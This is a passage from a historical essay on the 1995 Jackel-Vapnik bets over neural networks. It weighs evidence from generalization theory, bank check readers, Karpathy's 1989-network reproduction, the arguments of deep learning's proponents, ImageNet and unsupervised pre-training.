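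The evidence on that question is partial. Wilson reports that larger networks tend to be more compressible after training than smaller ones, and that recent bounds therefore get tighter as networks grow. This is the opposite of the VC account, and it would explain LeCun's result with 1,000 hidden units. Wilson calls the cause an open question, but suggests that as networks grow, simple solutions occupy a larger share of all the settings that fit the data. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit its training data, and found that it generalized competitively with normally trained networks. If this holds for large networks, the self-regulating training that LeCun and colleagues proposed in 1998 may help networks generalize but isn't essential.

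Wilson helped develop several of these bounds, so he has an interest here, but he is probably right that the failure to overfit is no longer a deep puzzle. That doesn't make Jackel right, because although the framework existed in theory in 2000, it took another 17 years for anyone to get a useful number out of it for a large network. Wilson himself says that these methods can't have been widely known in the field. The bounds also don't supply the conditions that Jackel wanted, since one can calculate them only after training and compressing the network. And Wilson leaves much of the original question open, including why neural networks learn useful features so efficiently, which he considers the main thing that sets them apart.

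### The theory in 2026

Even optimistic theorists do not claim that the theory Jackel bet on has since arrived. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe present understanding as "primitive". They write that engineers still find their training methods largely by trial and error, and that the mysteries are arguably deeper than they were one or two decades ago. One of their open problems is whether networks minimize some measure of complexity, and if so, which one. This is close to the question Breiman asked 31 years earlier about the effective number of parameters.

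They do think a theory is coming, which they call learning mechanics, and they expect it to look like physics. It would predict average behaviour accurately instead of guaranteeing the worst case, which amounts to giving up half of what Jackel asked for. Some useful pieces already exist, including one about the learning rate, the size of the steps that training takes. Under the usual conventions, the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider, and finding it for a very large network takes a lot of computation. Theorists studied what happens as the width goes to infinity and worked out how each setting should scale with it. With the right scaling, engineers can tune the learning rate on a small network and use the same value on a huge one.

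A Bell Labs engineer in 1995 would have welcomed that. But Simon and colleagues admit that the theory behind it doesn't fully explain how well it works at realistic sizes. No one can yet derive from first principles how fast a large model's error will fall with more data and computing power, even though the decline is smooth and easy to measure.

Jonathan Frankle, whose own research is on how networks learn, is gloomier. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *Embracing empiricism*, he said he didn't think the field had got any closer to a clear answer, and that any answers were out of date by the time anyone reached them because the systems kept growing. His best-known finding shows how odd the phenomena can be. Researchers can delete many of a trained network's connections with little harm. The small network that remains learns well if they retrain it from its original random weights, but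 badly if they give it new ones. Nobody has found an efficient way to identify the right small network without training the big one first.

Frankle's pessimism and Wilson's confidence are mostly compatible. Wilson is explaining why a network that has fitted its data also does well on new data, while Frankle wants to know how training produces such a network at all. Jackel's bet that people would understand *why big networks work well* covers both questions.

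### Whether theory has to come first

The bet reflected a disagreement about how a field ought to proceed. Vapnik opened his 1991 paper by complaining about the order in which learning researchers worked. In most applied problems, he wrote, one states the problem mathematically, finds a general principle for solving it, and then does the laborious work of developing an algorithm. Learning researchers, he said, had plenty of algorithms but no clear principle. He ended with the digit results, where methods that controlled complexity had beaten plain backpropagation, and concluded that dramatic gains require new principles rather than minor changes to algorithms.

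LeCun stated the opposing view most bluntly. In his Test of Time award talk at NIPS in 2017, Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because researchers didn't understand their own methods. LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong in a reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that engineering has "almost always" come before theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He said this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take on a complicated one only after it has become important in practice. He compared sticking to methods with good theory to looking for lost car keys under the street light.

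LeCun's examples are selective. Physicists had a theory of radio waves before anyone built a radio, and the support vector machine owes a good deal to a theory that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had been developing for decades. He also counts only inventions that succeeded. Alchemists also had impressive-looking methods but no theory, and most of what they hoped for was impossible. An outsider in 1995 couldn't have known from the lack of a theory whether neural networks would succeed.

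An outsider could have looked at the test error. Check readers were working on real checks, and their error rate on new examples could be measured without any theorem. If the observed error rate on 10,000 test images is about 1%, elementary statistics puts the true rate within roughly 0.2 percentage points of it, provided that new images come from the same source. That guarantee is far tighter than any of the bounds in this debate, and it is the strongest argument against demanding theory *first*. Frankle makes a broader version of this argument when he points out that other sciences get their knowledge from experiments. He recalls that when he was looking for a faculty job, someone asked him whether he planned to do anything "principled", which meant proving theorems.

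But a test set can't show why a network works, whether it will keep working when conditions change, or what to build next. Simon and colleagues want a theory partly because trial and error is expensive and governments will find it hard to regulate systems that nobody can describe clearly. These are good reasons to look for a theory, but they don't justify giving up networks in the meantime. LeCun agreed that the field needed better understanding and was organizing workshops to bring in mathematicians.

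If he was right about the usual order of events, Jackel's timing was much too hopeful. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of such engines 55 years later, in 1824. Simon and colleagues, who use the same example, note that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop. Jackel's deadline was five years after the handshake and 14 years after the paper that made backpropagation famous.

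## Would anyone still use 1995-style networks in 2005?

Vapnik's prediction fell due on 14 March 2005, ten years after he and Jackel made the bet. Hinton's paraphrase leaves out a few words of it. In the written bet, Vapnik predicted that "no one in his right mind" would by then use neural networks "essentially like those used in 1995". The phrase "in his right mind" helps Vapnik because he can disregard foolish users. The word "essentially" helps Jackel, since a network that has changed a little since 1995 still counts.

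### Evidence for each phrase

Since a single user refutes "no one", one well-documented case from around the deadline will do.

"In his right mind" is trickier, because Vapnik could say that anyone who used a neural network was not in his right mind, and then he could never lose. A fairer test is whether someone knew about the alternatives, stood to lose something by choosing badly, and used a network anyway. LeCun should probably not be the only witness, since he recalled in an interview that Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* summarizes that others sometimes saw people like him as "marginal crazy people".

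"Use" can mean several things. A bank uses a neural network if its machines run one every night, even if nobody there knows about it. A company also uses networks when it picks them for a new product, as does a researcher who trains one for an experiment. Deployment records can show what banks were running, but the evidence for companies and researchers is mostly what they published and what they could get funding for.

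Judging whether a network is "essentially like those used in 1995" requires an example from 1995, and the two bettors, Jackel and Vapnik, had helped to provide one. *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel, Vapnik and colleagues, 1995) compared methods of reading handwritten digits. The group's convolutional networks of the 1990s ranged from LeNet-1, with about 2,600 weights, to LeNet-5, with 60,000. These networks used S-shaped activation functions and learned from labelled images by backpropagation. A network in use in 2005 should resemble them in design and training to count in Jackel's favour.

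### Bank checks

The best evidence comes from banks, which wanted machines to read the amount that customers write in digits on a check. The Bell Labs system first found the places on the check where the amount might be. It then cut the writing there into pieces in several ways, because the boundaries between digits weren't known in advance. LeNet-5 scored each piece as one of 95 printable characters or as rubbish. The system then chose the best-scoring sequence that formed a valid amount, or left the check to a human operator if its confidence was too low.

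Banks considered a check reader worth buying if it read 50% of checks correctly and misread no more than 1%, with people handling the rest. The Bell Labs system was one of the first to reach that standard on a realistic mix of business and personal checks. On 646 machine-printed business checks, it read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. The team's previous system had read only 68% correctly at the same error rate. Systems integrators tested the reader independently in 1995 and found it better than its commercial rivals. NCR, which made banking machines, built the reader into its products, and several US banks were using it from June 1996.

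In *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio put the system's volume at millions of checks per month, and by late 1998 the team put it at millions per day. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) estimated that the system was reading between 10% and 20% of all US checks by the late 1990s. He was estimating the success of his own invention, but the figure is plausible. Americans were writing roughly 40 billion checks a year at the time, so 10% would be about 11 million a day.

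There is less evidence for 2005 itself. Active Archives, a website that takes its text from Wikipedia, extends the figure of over 10% into the early 2000s, but it is a weak source and its claim stops short of March 2005. Still, Vapnik would have been right only if every one of those banks had retired its machines by the deadline, and banks don't usually discard equipment that works and saves them wages.

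A bank with millions of checks to read each day could reasonably prefer a network to an SVM, because the two were close in accuracy and SVMs needed far more computation. By 1998 LeNet-5 had an error rate of 0.8% on the standard digit test when trained with extra, artificially distorted images, and the best SVM had also reached 0.8%. An ordinary SVM misread 1.4% of characters and needed about 14 million multiplications and additions to read each one, and the most accurate kind needed about twice as many. LeNet-1 misread 1.7% but needed only about 100,000.

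Vapnik bet that people would not use 1995-style networks in 2005, whether or not they were still buying them. A bank running a nine-year-old machine that year therefore seems to count against him, though one could fairly object that the bank hadn't really made a choice.

### Other users

Hinton mentioned credit card fraud detection in *The ups and downs of back propagation*, which suggests that the check readers weren't the only exception. But he was talking about the late 1990s and named no company, so this is only supporting evidence.

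Simard and colleagues provide better evidence, because they were making a fresh choice in 2003. At Microsoft Research, they wrote advice for engineers on getting good results from neural networks on documents. They complained of a "confusing plethora" of network methods in the literature and in industry, which suggests that people were still using networks. Their main advice was to get as large a training set as possible, if necessary by distorting existing images, and then to use convolutional networks. With a new kind of distortion that imitates the wobble of a hand, their convolutional network misread 0.4% of the standard test digits, while an ordinary network with one hidden layer misread 0.7%.

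One might discount Simard's preference because he was a Bell Labs veteran, but his co-author John Platt had devised one of the standard algorithms for training SVMs and knew them about as well as anyone except Vapnik. Platt still co-wrote a paper recommending convolutional networks for this job, which seems to satisfy the wager's "in his right mind" condition.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, was also paying for networks. According to *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI*, notes on a lecture by LeCun (2017), one of his first projects at New York University was a convolutional network that helped a robot avoid obstacles. DARPA officials saw it work and funded a larger project called Learning Applied to Ground Robots. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) includes the larger project in its timeline of the agency's programmes. LeCun arrived at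 the university in 2003, so the first robot probably predates the deadline, though the notes don't give a date.

### The collapse of research interest

Vapnik was much closer to the truth about his own profession, most of which had turned to other methods by the late 1990s. Researchers in computer vision and speech recognition also ignored networks, according to a *Nature* review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton quoted on the blog of Cadence, a maker of chip design software. Alspector and Dietterich write that networks had also fallen somewhat behind SVMs in performance before about 2010.

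By their account, DARPA started a neural network programme in 1988 and kept it going for eight years, and its evaluations found networks clearly superior at recognizing speech, military targets and sonar signals. DARPA didn't start another programme devoted to them until 2009, so in March 2005 a researcher who wanted its money for neural networks had to get it through a programme about something else, such as robots.

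Even LeCun stopped working on neural networks. When AT&T split itself up in 1996, he stayed with AT&T while the engineers who had turned his group's research into products went to a new company, Lucent, and the project dissolved. The patents on convolutional networks went to NCR, where, LeCun told Mitchell, nobody had any idea what a convolutional network was. LeCun became a department head and decided that his group would no longer work on machine learning at all. The group developed DjVu, a format for compressing scanned documents so that people could send them over the internet.

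He places this break between 1995 and 2001 in the lecture notes, and between 1996 and 2002 in the oral history. The break was not complete, because he and his colleagues spent two years of it writing up the check reader for their 1998 paper. He left AT&T in early 2002 to resume work on neural networks.

LeCun, the best-known champion of neural networks, spent half a decade on image compression. This seems to support Vapnik's prediction, although LeCun's reasons were largely corporate. He said he had been depressed at losing work he was proud of, and the check readers were still running. Vapnik might reply that he had bet on what people would do, whatever their reasons.

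When LeCun returned to neural networks, few people were still working on them. He and Bottou released their neural network simulator as free software in 2002, but LeCun wrote that few people were interested by then. He thinks interest declined because, before the internet, large labelled data sets existed for only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech, and researchers had to write their software from scratch. If he is right, this would help explain why networks survived in check reading while most researchers, who worked on tasks with less data, turned to other methods.

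### The 2012 ImageNet winner

The check readers clearly count as "essentially like" the networks of 1995, since they were networks from the mid-1990s. The convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, seven years after the deadline, is a harder case. If it still counts as essentially like those of 1995, then so does almost any network in use in 2005.

Entrants in the competition had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton brought the error rate down from 25% to 16%, counting an answer as wrong only if the right category was not among the program's five best guesses. Here is how their network compares with LeNet-5:

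| | LeNet-5 | 2012 winner |
|---|---|---|
| **Layout** | Convolutional layers, then fully connected ones | The same |
| **Training** | Backpropagation on labelled images | The same |
| **Weights** | 60,000 | About 60 million |
| **Training images** | 60,000 digits | About 1.3 million photographs |
| **Categories** | 10 | 1,000 |
| **Response curve** | S-shaped | Zero for negative sums, a straight line for positive ones |
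| **Hardware** | Workstation | Graphics processors |

The number of training images makes the gap look a little larger than it was. LeCun's team had trained LeNet-5 on about 500,000 images of characters for the check reader, although each was much smaller than a photograph.

The new response curve, called a ReLU, matters because backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of the curve, g′, at every layer. The commonest S-shaped curve, the logistic function, has a slope of at most 0.25. Leaving the weights aside, eight such layers shrink the signal to at most

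0.25⁸ ≈ 1/65,000

of its original size, so the lowest layers hardly learn. A ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 whenever its sum is positive. LeCun's networks used a steeper S-shaped curve that suffered less from this problem, but it too goes flat when the sums are large. The 2012 network also used dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

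Proponents disagree about how significant these changes were. Hinton, quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, credited the revival to better hardware, more data and "a slight improvement in the techniques". LeCun gives the techniques more weight, writing that ReLUs and dropout made it possible to train networks of a dozen layers with backpropagation alone. If the old networks could not have done this even with faster hardware and more data, the improvement in techniques was more than slight.

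### Karpathy's reproduction of the 1989 network

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, ran an experiment in 2022 that helps to separate the effects of techniques from those of data. He rebuilt the digit network that LeCun published in 1989, which had 9,760 weights and 7,291 training images. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a classroom exercise based on Karpathy's work, points out that the original was a real-world application trained end to end, whereas engineers had set some of the weights in earlier networks by hand. LeCun's network misread 5.0% of its 2,007 test images. Karpathy's copy misread 4.09%, but he had to use a substitute for the original images, which he believed were lost.

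He then trained the network with modern techniques, with about seven times as much data, and with both. The size and basic design of the network stayed the same. These were the error rates on the test images:

| | 1989 techniques | Modern techniques |
|---|---|---|
| **7,291 training images** | 4.09% | 1.59% |
| **50,000 training images** | 2.74% | 1.25% |

The techniques removed 2.50 percentage points of error with the small training set and 1.49 with the large one. The extra data removed 1.35 points with the old techniques but only 0.34 with the new ones. Averaging each pair gives

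techniques: (2.50 + 1.49)/2 ≈ 2.0 points
data: (1.35 + 0.34)/2 ≈ 0.8 points

so about 70% of the improvement came from techniques. Fraida Fund's lecture notes report a classroom version of the experiment with somewhat different results: 4.14% for the basic network, 2.09% with new techniques, 3.05% with more data and 1.31% with both. By the same calculation, techniques account for about two thirds.

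This seems to favour Vapnik, since it suggests that the methods of 1989 had much room for improvement. But some of Karpathy's "modern" techniques were not new. He added them in stages, first changing the measure of error, which raised the error rate slightly, to 4.38%. A newer way of choosing the size of each training step lowered it to 3.59%. Shifting the training images by up to one pixel in each direction and training for longer reduced it to 2.19%. Dropout and ReLUs, with still more training, reduced it to 1.59%.

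The shifted images therefore account for 1.40 of the 2.50 points, and LeCun's team was already using them in the 1990s. The team had added 540,000 distorted digits to LeNet-5's training set, which cut its error rate from 0.95% to 0.8%. Karpathy also found that switching to ReLUs did little on its own. A Bell Labs engineer could thus have achieved over half of the gain from techniques at the time of the bet, although the exact share depends on the order of the changes. The smaller steps may also be partly luck, as one percentage point is only 20 test images.

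Results from a tiny network can't show how much the newer techniques mattered in 2012. Karpathy noted that many later inventions only become useful in much larger models, and he expected that further big gains on his digits would have required a larger network and a better computer. But his experiment does show that the old design had been capable of far better results than anyone was getting from it. Fund likewise concludes that the network always had the capacity but wasn't learning the best weights.

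On balance, the 2012 winner resembles the networks of 1995 in design and training method, though it is larger, so a member of Jackel's department could have quickly understood a description of it.

### Settling the second bet

Jackel won the second bet, however much weight one gives to network size. On a broad reading of "essentially", the networks that Simard and colleagues recommended in 2003 count against Vapnik, and so does LeCun's robot. On the narrowest reading, the check readers still count against him, unless every bank had switched them off by March 2005.

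Vapnik's prediction is still wrong if "no one" is read loosely as "nobody worth mentioning", because a system that had recently been reading a tenth of the country's checks was a significant exception. He would have been right only if he had predicted that hardly any machine learning researchers would *choose* such networks for new work.

Vapnik would have won that bet. Nobody seems to have measured the exact share of new research, but the indirect evidence all favors him. LeCun told Mitchell that reviewers at the main machine learning conferences rejected most neural network papers until 2007 or 2008. Around 2003, LeCun, Hinton and Bengio started a series of Canadian-funded workshops and summer schools to revive interest in neural networks, which they would hardly have needed to do if interest had not faded. The prediction would have been true only of machine learning specialists, since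 Cardon and colleagues found a large neural network literature across the sciences. It would also not have stayed true for long, because by LeCun's dates reviewers began to change their minds two or three years after the deadline.

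## Which method would win, and the proponents' reasons

Neither dinner bet depended on whether neural networks were better than support vector machines. Other proponents took positions on that question before 2012, mostly in talks and slides, and gave their reasons at length. They didn't phrase their statements as bets, so a reader has to work out what would have proved each one wrong.

### What the proponents put on record

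The earliest and mildest statement comes from a 1998 paper on document recognition, in which LeCun and colleagues urged engineers to rely more on automatic learning and less on hand-designed rules. They did not predict which method would lose or when. Engineers could have followed this advice almost as well with an SVM that learned from raw pixels as with a neural network.

Hinton and his student Ruslan Salakhutdinov came closer to making a forecast, but they wrote it after the event. In *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* (2006), they described autoencoders, networks that squeeze their input through a narrow middle layer and learn to reconstruct it. They wrote that it had been "obvious since the 1980s" that backpropagation would work very well on deep autoencoders once researchers had sufficiently fast computers, large data sets and starting weights already near a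 good solution. Researchers now had all three, they said. Their claim covered only data compression, though it could easily be read as a general prediction about neural networks.

LeCun was blunter in August 2006, when he told his audience in *Deep Learning for Generic Object Recognition* that "we will not solve the perception problem with kernel machines", which he called glorified template matchers. He added a conjecture, which he credited to Hinton, that nobody would solve perception without first working out how to train deep architectures, meaning models with many layers. At a summer school in July 2007, LeCun (2007) went further and called training "Deep Belief Networks" a necessary step towards recognizing objects regardless of position, angle and lighting. Strictly, the layers of a deep belief network learn one at a time from unlabelled data, but LeCun may have been using the name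 for any deep network, which would make his claim much more likely to be correct.

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yann LeCun wrote the fullest version of the case in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (2007), which combined theorems, experiments and an appeal to colleagues, and appeared in a book about kernel machines. They sorted research strategies into three kinds, an idea they took from Hinton. "Defeatism" meant designing features by hand for each task, "denial" meant trusting that kernel machines could learn anything, and "optimism" meant looking for one learning method that would cover most of what animals can do. These labels were meant to win converts, but Bengio and LeCun also said that kernel machines had a place in AI, especially on top of features that a deep network had learned.

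Hinton made the argument in a talk at Google on 29 November 2007. According to the abstract of Google Tech Talks' *The Next Generation of Neural Networks* (2007), the networks of the 1980s had disappointed people because there was never enough labelled data and because learning was much too slow in networks with many layers. Hinton said that learning one layer of features at a time could now overcome both problems. The blog post *Geoffrey Hinton on the next generation of NNets* (2007) recommended the talk to anyone who, like its writer, had "lost all interest in the mid-1990s".

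The broadest forecast came a week later, in LeCun's slides of December 2007. He summed up the view of a workshop on deep learning that complex tasks such as vision, speech and language would "ultimately" run on deep hierarchical systems. The following September, LeCun (2008) listed SVMs in *End-to-End Learning* among the methods that were "very useful" but "won't take us there". "There" referred to machines with millions of weights that learn a whole task with as little built-in knowledge as possible.

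| Date | Claim | Kind | What would have refuted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Learning should replace much hand design | Advocacy | Nothing definite |
| July 2006 | Deep autoencoders now compress data well, as expected | Report of a result | Failure to reproduce it |
| August 2006 | Kernel machines will not solve perception | Forecast | A kernel machine that did |
| 2007 | Researchers aiming at AI should study deep architectures | Advocacy, with theorems | Errors in the theorems |
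| July 2007 | Vision requires deep belief networks | Forecast about means | Good vision without them |
| November 2007 | Layer-by-layer learning overcomes the old problems | Claim about the present | Failure on larger tasks |
| December 2007 | Vision, speech and language will use deep systems | Forecast | Lasting success of shallow ones |

None of the three forecasts has a deadline, so a critic could never have declared the December 2007 one a failure. But they name a winner and a loser, which makes them more informative than the advocacy. All three rest on the same three premises: perception needs several layers of learned features, kernel machines can only match templates, and people can train deep networks.

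### Several layers of learned features

LeCun liked to explain the first premise with a puzzle about parity. Take d switches and ask whether an odd number of them are on. A deep circuit can compare the switches in pairs, then compare the results in pairs, and so on. It needs d − 1 gates in about log₂ d layers. A circuit with two layers, in which each first-layer gate recognizes one pattern of switches, needs

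2^(d−1) gates

because it has to list every pattern with an odd number on. For 20 switches that is 524,288 gates against 19. If recognizing an airplane is at all like this, with edges making up parts and parts making up objects, a shallow model might need an absurd number of units.

LeCun had two supporting reasons. First, he counted 10 to 20 layers of neurons between a primate's retina and the region where its brain identifies objects. Second, he and Bengio pointed out that a useful vision system would have to recognize thousands of kinds of object, and they doubted that engineers could design features by hand for each one.

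Skeptics could answer that depth is never strictly necessary, because a theorem shows that a network with a single hidden layer, or a kernel machine, can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The proponents accepted the theorem but replied that it doesn't limit how many units the shallow model needs. This is a fair reply, but parity supports it less well than it seems to. Bengio and LeCun proved that a machine with Gaussian kernels needs at least 2^(d−1) templates to compute the parity of d bits if every template must be a training example. But they also noted that d + 1 templates are enough if training can move them. A shallow model with *learned* features therefore handles parity easily, so the example is a better argument for learning features than for having many layers.

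The more practical objection was that hand-designed features worked. Caltech-101 is a collection of photographs in 101 categories, with 30 training images for each. In March 2009 LeCun reported in *Learning Hierarchies of Invariant Visual Features* that an ordinary convolutional network recognized 26.0% of the test images. An SVM using standard SIFT features, which summarize the directions of edges around many points in an image, recognized 66.2%. LeCun wrote "OUCH!" beside the figures. For an engineer sorting photographs in 2009 with few labelled examples, the SVM was the right choice.

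Computer vision researchers held to this view for a long time. LeCun told Mitchell that in 2011 he submitted a paper on a convolutional network that labelled every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belonged to. By his account, the network matched the best results and ran 50 times faster than its nearest rival, but all three reviewers were very negative. One asked why anyone would learn features when they could build them in by hand. LeCun is describing his own rejected paper, so the reviewers may have had better points than he remembers. But the question was natural for researchers whose hand-built features had been winning.

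### Kernel machines as template matchers

The second premise follows from how an SVM with a Gaussian kernel scores a new image x:

f(x) = b + Σ αᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Each xᵢ is a training image, αᵢ is its learned weight, and σ sets how similar two images must be to count as alike. When σ is small, only the nearest training images have any influence, so the machine gives the right answer only if it has stored something close to the new image.

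Pixel by pixel, though, a picture of a truck is not close to the same picture shifted a few pixels to the left. Bengio and LeCun worked out the consequence. Suppose that images of trucks can vary in d independent ways, over a range R in each, and that one template covers a distance r. The number of templates the machine needs is then of the order of

(R/r)^d

If a truck can vary in horizontal position, vertical position, size, tilt, brightness and contrast, and covering each range takes ten templates, the machine needs a million templates for one truck seen from one side. A larger σ makes each template cover more, but it also flattens the boundary between the classes. Bengio and LeCun proved that with a very large σ an SVM's boundary becomes a flat plane, which can't separate trucks from cars.

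They tested this on photographs of 50 toys in five categories, training on 25 toys and testing on the other 25. With plain backgrounds, an SVM misclassified 11.6% of the test images and a convolutional network 6.0%. The network had already passed the SVM, with an error rate of 10.4%, after an eighth of the training time. This account would also explain the much wider gap on cluttered images, where the same kind of SVM had an error rate of 43.3%. Most of the pixels in those images belong to the background, so most of the similarity score depended on it.

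An SVM user could reasonably object that this was the wrong test. Most people who wanted good results on photographs computed features like SIFT first and had the SVM compare those instead of raw pixels. Templates do well on raw digits, which come centred and scaled. LeCun's 2006 slides list an SVM that reached 0.56% error on straightened digits with shifted copies in training, against 0.38% for the best convolutional network. The mathematical argument also covers only local kernels, which look at nearby examples, and SVM users can choose other kernels.

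The argument is also weak because a kernel can be any suitable measure of similarity, including one computed from the features of a trained network. LeCun's hybrid of the two methods, the most accurate system on the cluttered toys, worked this way. Bengio and LeCun showed only that kernel machines are poor at perception when someone has chosen the features in advance and chosen badly. To show that no hand-chosen features would work, they had to rely on the first premise.

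### Whether anyone could train deep networks

Skeptics found the third premise the hardest to believe, and the proponents partly agreed. On a 2006 slide, LeCun asked whether the field had solved the problem of training deep architectures and answered "NO!". Bengio and LeCun wrote that until very recently, most experiments had found deep networks no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often worse. Convolutional networks were the exception. Bengio and LeCun had no definitive explanation for this, but suspected that having so few free weights helped.

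The usual explanation for the failures was poor local minima, shallow valleys in the error surface where training can get stuck. LeCun met this objection in 2007 with about the smallest network possible, which has one input, one hidden unit and one output:

output = w₂ g(w₁ x)

where g is a symmetrical S-shaped curve. The network has to return 0.5 for an input of 0.5, and −0.5 for −0.5. If some pair of weights (w₁, w₂) does this, then (−w₁, −w₂) does it equally well, since the two sign changes cancel. Halfway between these two solutions both weights are zero and the output is always zero, which is useless. On a bowl-shaped surface the point halfway between two lowest points would be just as low, so even this toy network has a non-convex surface.

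But the two valleys are equally deep, and it doesn't matter which one training finds. LeCun argued that many local minima in large networks are of this harmless kind. In a network with one hidden layer of H units, one can flip the signs around any unit and shuffle the units in any order, so every solution has

2^H × H!

equivalent copies. With only ten hidden units that makes about 3.7 billion. He also said that training was unreliable mainly when a network was barely large enough for its task. His remedy was to make the network much larger than necessary and then restrain it, a lesson he credited to SVMs. To people who thought that only he could get convolutional networks to work, he pointed out that a programmer named Mike O'Neill had posted a working one on a website for hobbyists.

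These arguments did not prove that training would avoid bad minima. The symmetry argument explains why there are many equivalent minima but doesn't rule out bad ones, and LeCun based his claim that large networks train consistently on experience. The other standard complaint, that networks had no useful guarantee of performance on new data, was correct, and it is why Jackel lost his bet on theory.

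### Speech recognition and ImageNet

The first big test came in speech recognition, where the established method was a hidden Markov model combined with Gaussian mixtures, rather than an SVM. The hidden Markov model treats a word as a sequence of sounds, and the Gaussian mixtures score how well each short slice of audio fits each sound. Proponents replaced the mixtures with a deep network and kept most of the rest. In 2009 Hinton's group trained such a network on graphics processors, and according to Understanding AI, the quality of the results surprised Hinton.

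The clearest figures are from Microsoft. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, used about 300 hours of recorded telephone conversations. Their best system with Gaussian mixtures got 27.4% of the words wrong. Replacing the mixtures with a deep network cut the error rate to 18.5%, a reduction of about a third. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls that within 18 months of the first papers, basically every speech recognizer on a mobile phone used a neural network.

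This was strong evidence that people could train deep networks on a serious task. It was weaker evidence for learned features, because the early speech networks still took features designed by engineers as their input. It was no evidence about kernel machines. Speech engineers had less to give up than machine learning theorists did. LeCun had remarked in 2007 that they weren't afraid of non-convex methods, which had long worked better for them.

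ImageNet tested all three premises together. SVMs won the competition in 2010 and 2011, with hardly any improvement between the two years. In 2012, Hinton's group cut the error rate from 25% to 16% with its convolutional network, while the best entry from any other team had an error rate of 26.2%. That team and the earlier winners had used good hand-designed features, which addresses the complaint about the toys. Fei-Fei Li, who had created the competition, wrote that most of her colleagues had regarded neural networks as "a dusty artifact". LeCun reportedly stood up and said, "This is proof," after Krizhevsky presented the network in Florence.

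The 2012 network proved that a deep network could beat hand-designed features at recognizing objects, given enough labels. The SVM had won by 40 points on Caltech-101, which supplied 30 labelled images per category, but the network won by about ten points on ImageNet, which supplied about 1,300. The 2012 network was also bigger and used newer techniques, but the amount of labelled data is probably the main reason the order reversed. The skeptics had been right about small data sets, but they expected data sets to stay small for longer than they did.

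The proponents were right about the direction. LeCun's August 2006 forecast that kernel machines would never solve perception has held for 20 years, and no kernel machine with hand-designed features has come near the lead in vision since 2012. A single competition can't establish that they *never* will, however.

### How unsupervised pre-training worked

The proponents were much less accurate about how neural networks would succeed. Between 2006 and about 2011, the leading proponents thought that deep networks would need unsupervised pre-training, in which each layer learns from unlabelled data before the whole network learns its task. LeCun told Mitchell that he, Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Ng, who led a group at Stanford, had all been "obsessed" with it.

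Hinton and Salakhutdinov's version starts with a two-layer network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. One layer holds the pixels vᵢ and the other a set of feature detectors hⱼ. All of them are either on (1) or off (0), and every pixel has a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to every detector. Each combination of pixels and features has an energy,

E(v, h) = −Σ bᵢvᵢ − Σ bⱼhⱼ − Σ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

where the b terms set how readily each unit turns on by itself. Low energy means high probability, so training should lower the energy of real images and raise that of everything else. In practice it goes like this:

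1. The program shows the machine a training image and turns each feature on with probability s(bⱼ + Σ vᵢwᵢⱼ), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).
2. It uses these features to reconstruct the pixels by the same rule in reverse.
3. It works out the features again, this time from the reconstruction.
4. It changes each weight by

Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩recon)

The angle brackets stand for how often pixel i and feature j are on together, first with real images and then with reconstructions, and ε is a small step size. Training uses no labels, and the weights stabilize once the reconstructions resemble the real images, because the two terms then cancel.

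The program then trains a second machine on the first layer's features, and a third on the second's. Finally, it stacks the layers, adds an output layer and trains the whole network by backpropagation, which now only has to make small adjustments.

Pre-training did what Hinton and Salakhutdinov said it would. One of their autoencoders compressed drawings of curves from 784 pixels to six numbers. With pre-training, it reconstructed the curves almost perfectly, but without it, the network always produced the average of all the training images, however long they trained it. On the standard digit test, a pre-trained network misclassified 1.2% of the 10,000 test images, compared with 1.6% for the best network that started from random weights and 1.4% for SVMs.

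They thought it worked because images contain far more information than labels, and the sizes of their network and dataset support this explanation. Their digit network had layers of 784, 500, 500, 2,000 and 10 units, so it had about 1.66 million weights. The 60,000 labels contain at most about 199,000 bits, or about an eighth of a bit per weight. That is too little to determine the weights, but 60,000 images of 784 pixels each might contain enough.

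Bengio and LeCun instead thought pre-training helped mostly by starting backpropagation near a better solution. Other experiments by Bengio's group had shown that simple autoencoders worked about as well as Boltzmann machines, while training each layer in turn on the labels worked less well. More labelled data would make pre-training unnecessary if the problem was a shortage of information, and better random starting weights would do so if the problem was a bad starting point. Both predictions turned out to be at least partly true.

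### The results that made it unnecessary

The first signs were in LeCun's own slides of March 2009. He noted beside the 26% result on Caltech-101 that a network had too many weights to learn from so few labels, "or so we thought". He then made two changes between the layers. Rectification took the absolute value of each unit's output, so that a feature counted the same whether it was strongly positive or negative. Normalization adjusted each output for how active its neighbours were. With both changes, a network trained only on labels recognized 60% of the images. Pre-training brought his best result to 67.2%, slightly above the SVM's 66.2%.

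The best network therefore gained 34 of its 41-point lead over the first without any pre-training, though the split isn't exact because the networks differed in other details too. LeCun noticed the effect at the time and called rectification the crucial ingredient, but he presented it in a talk mainly about learning from unlabelled data.

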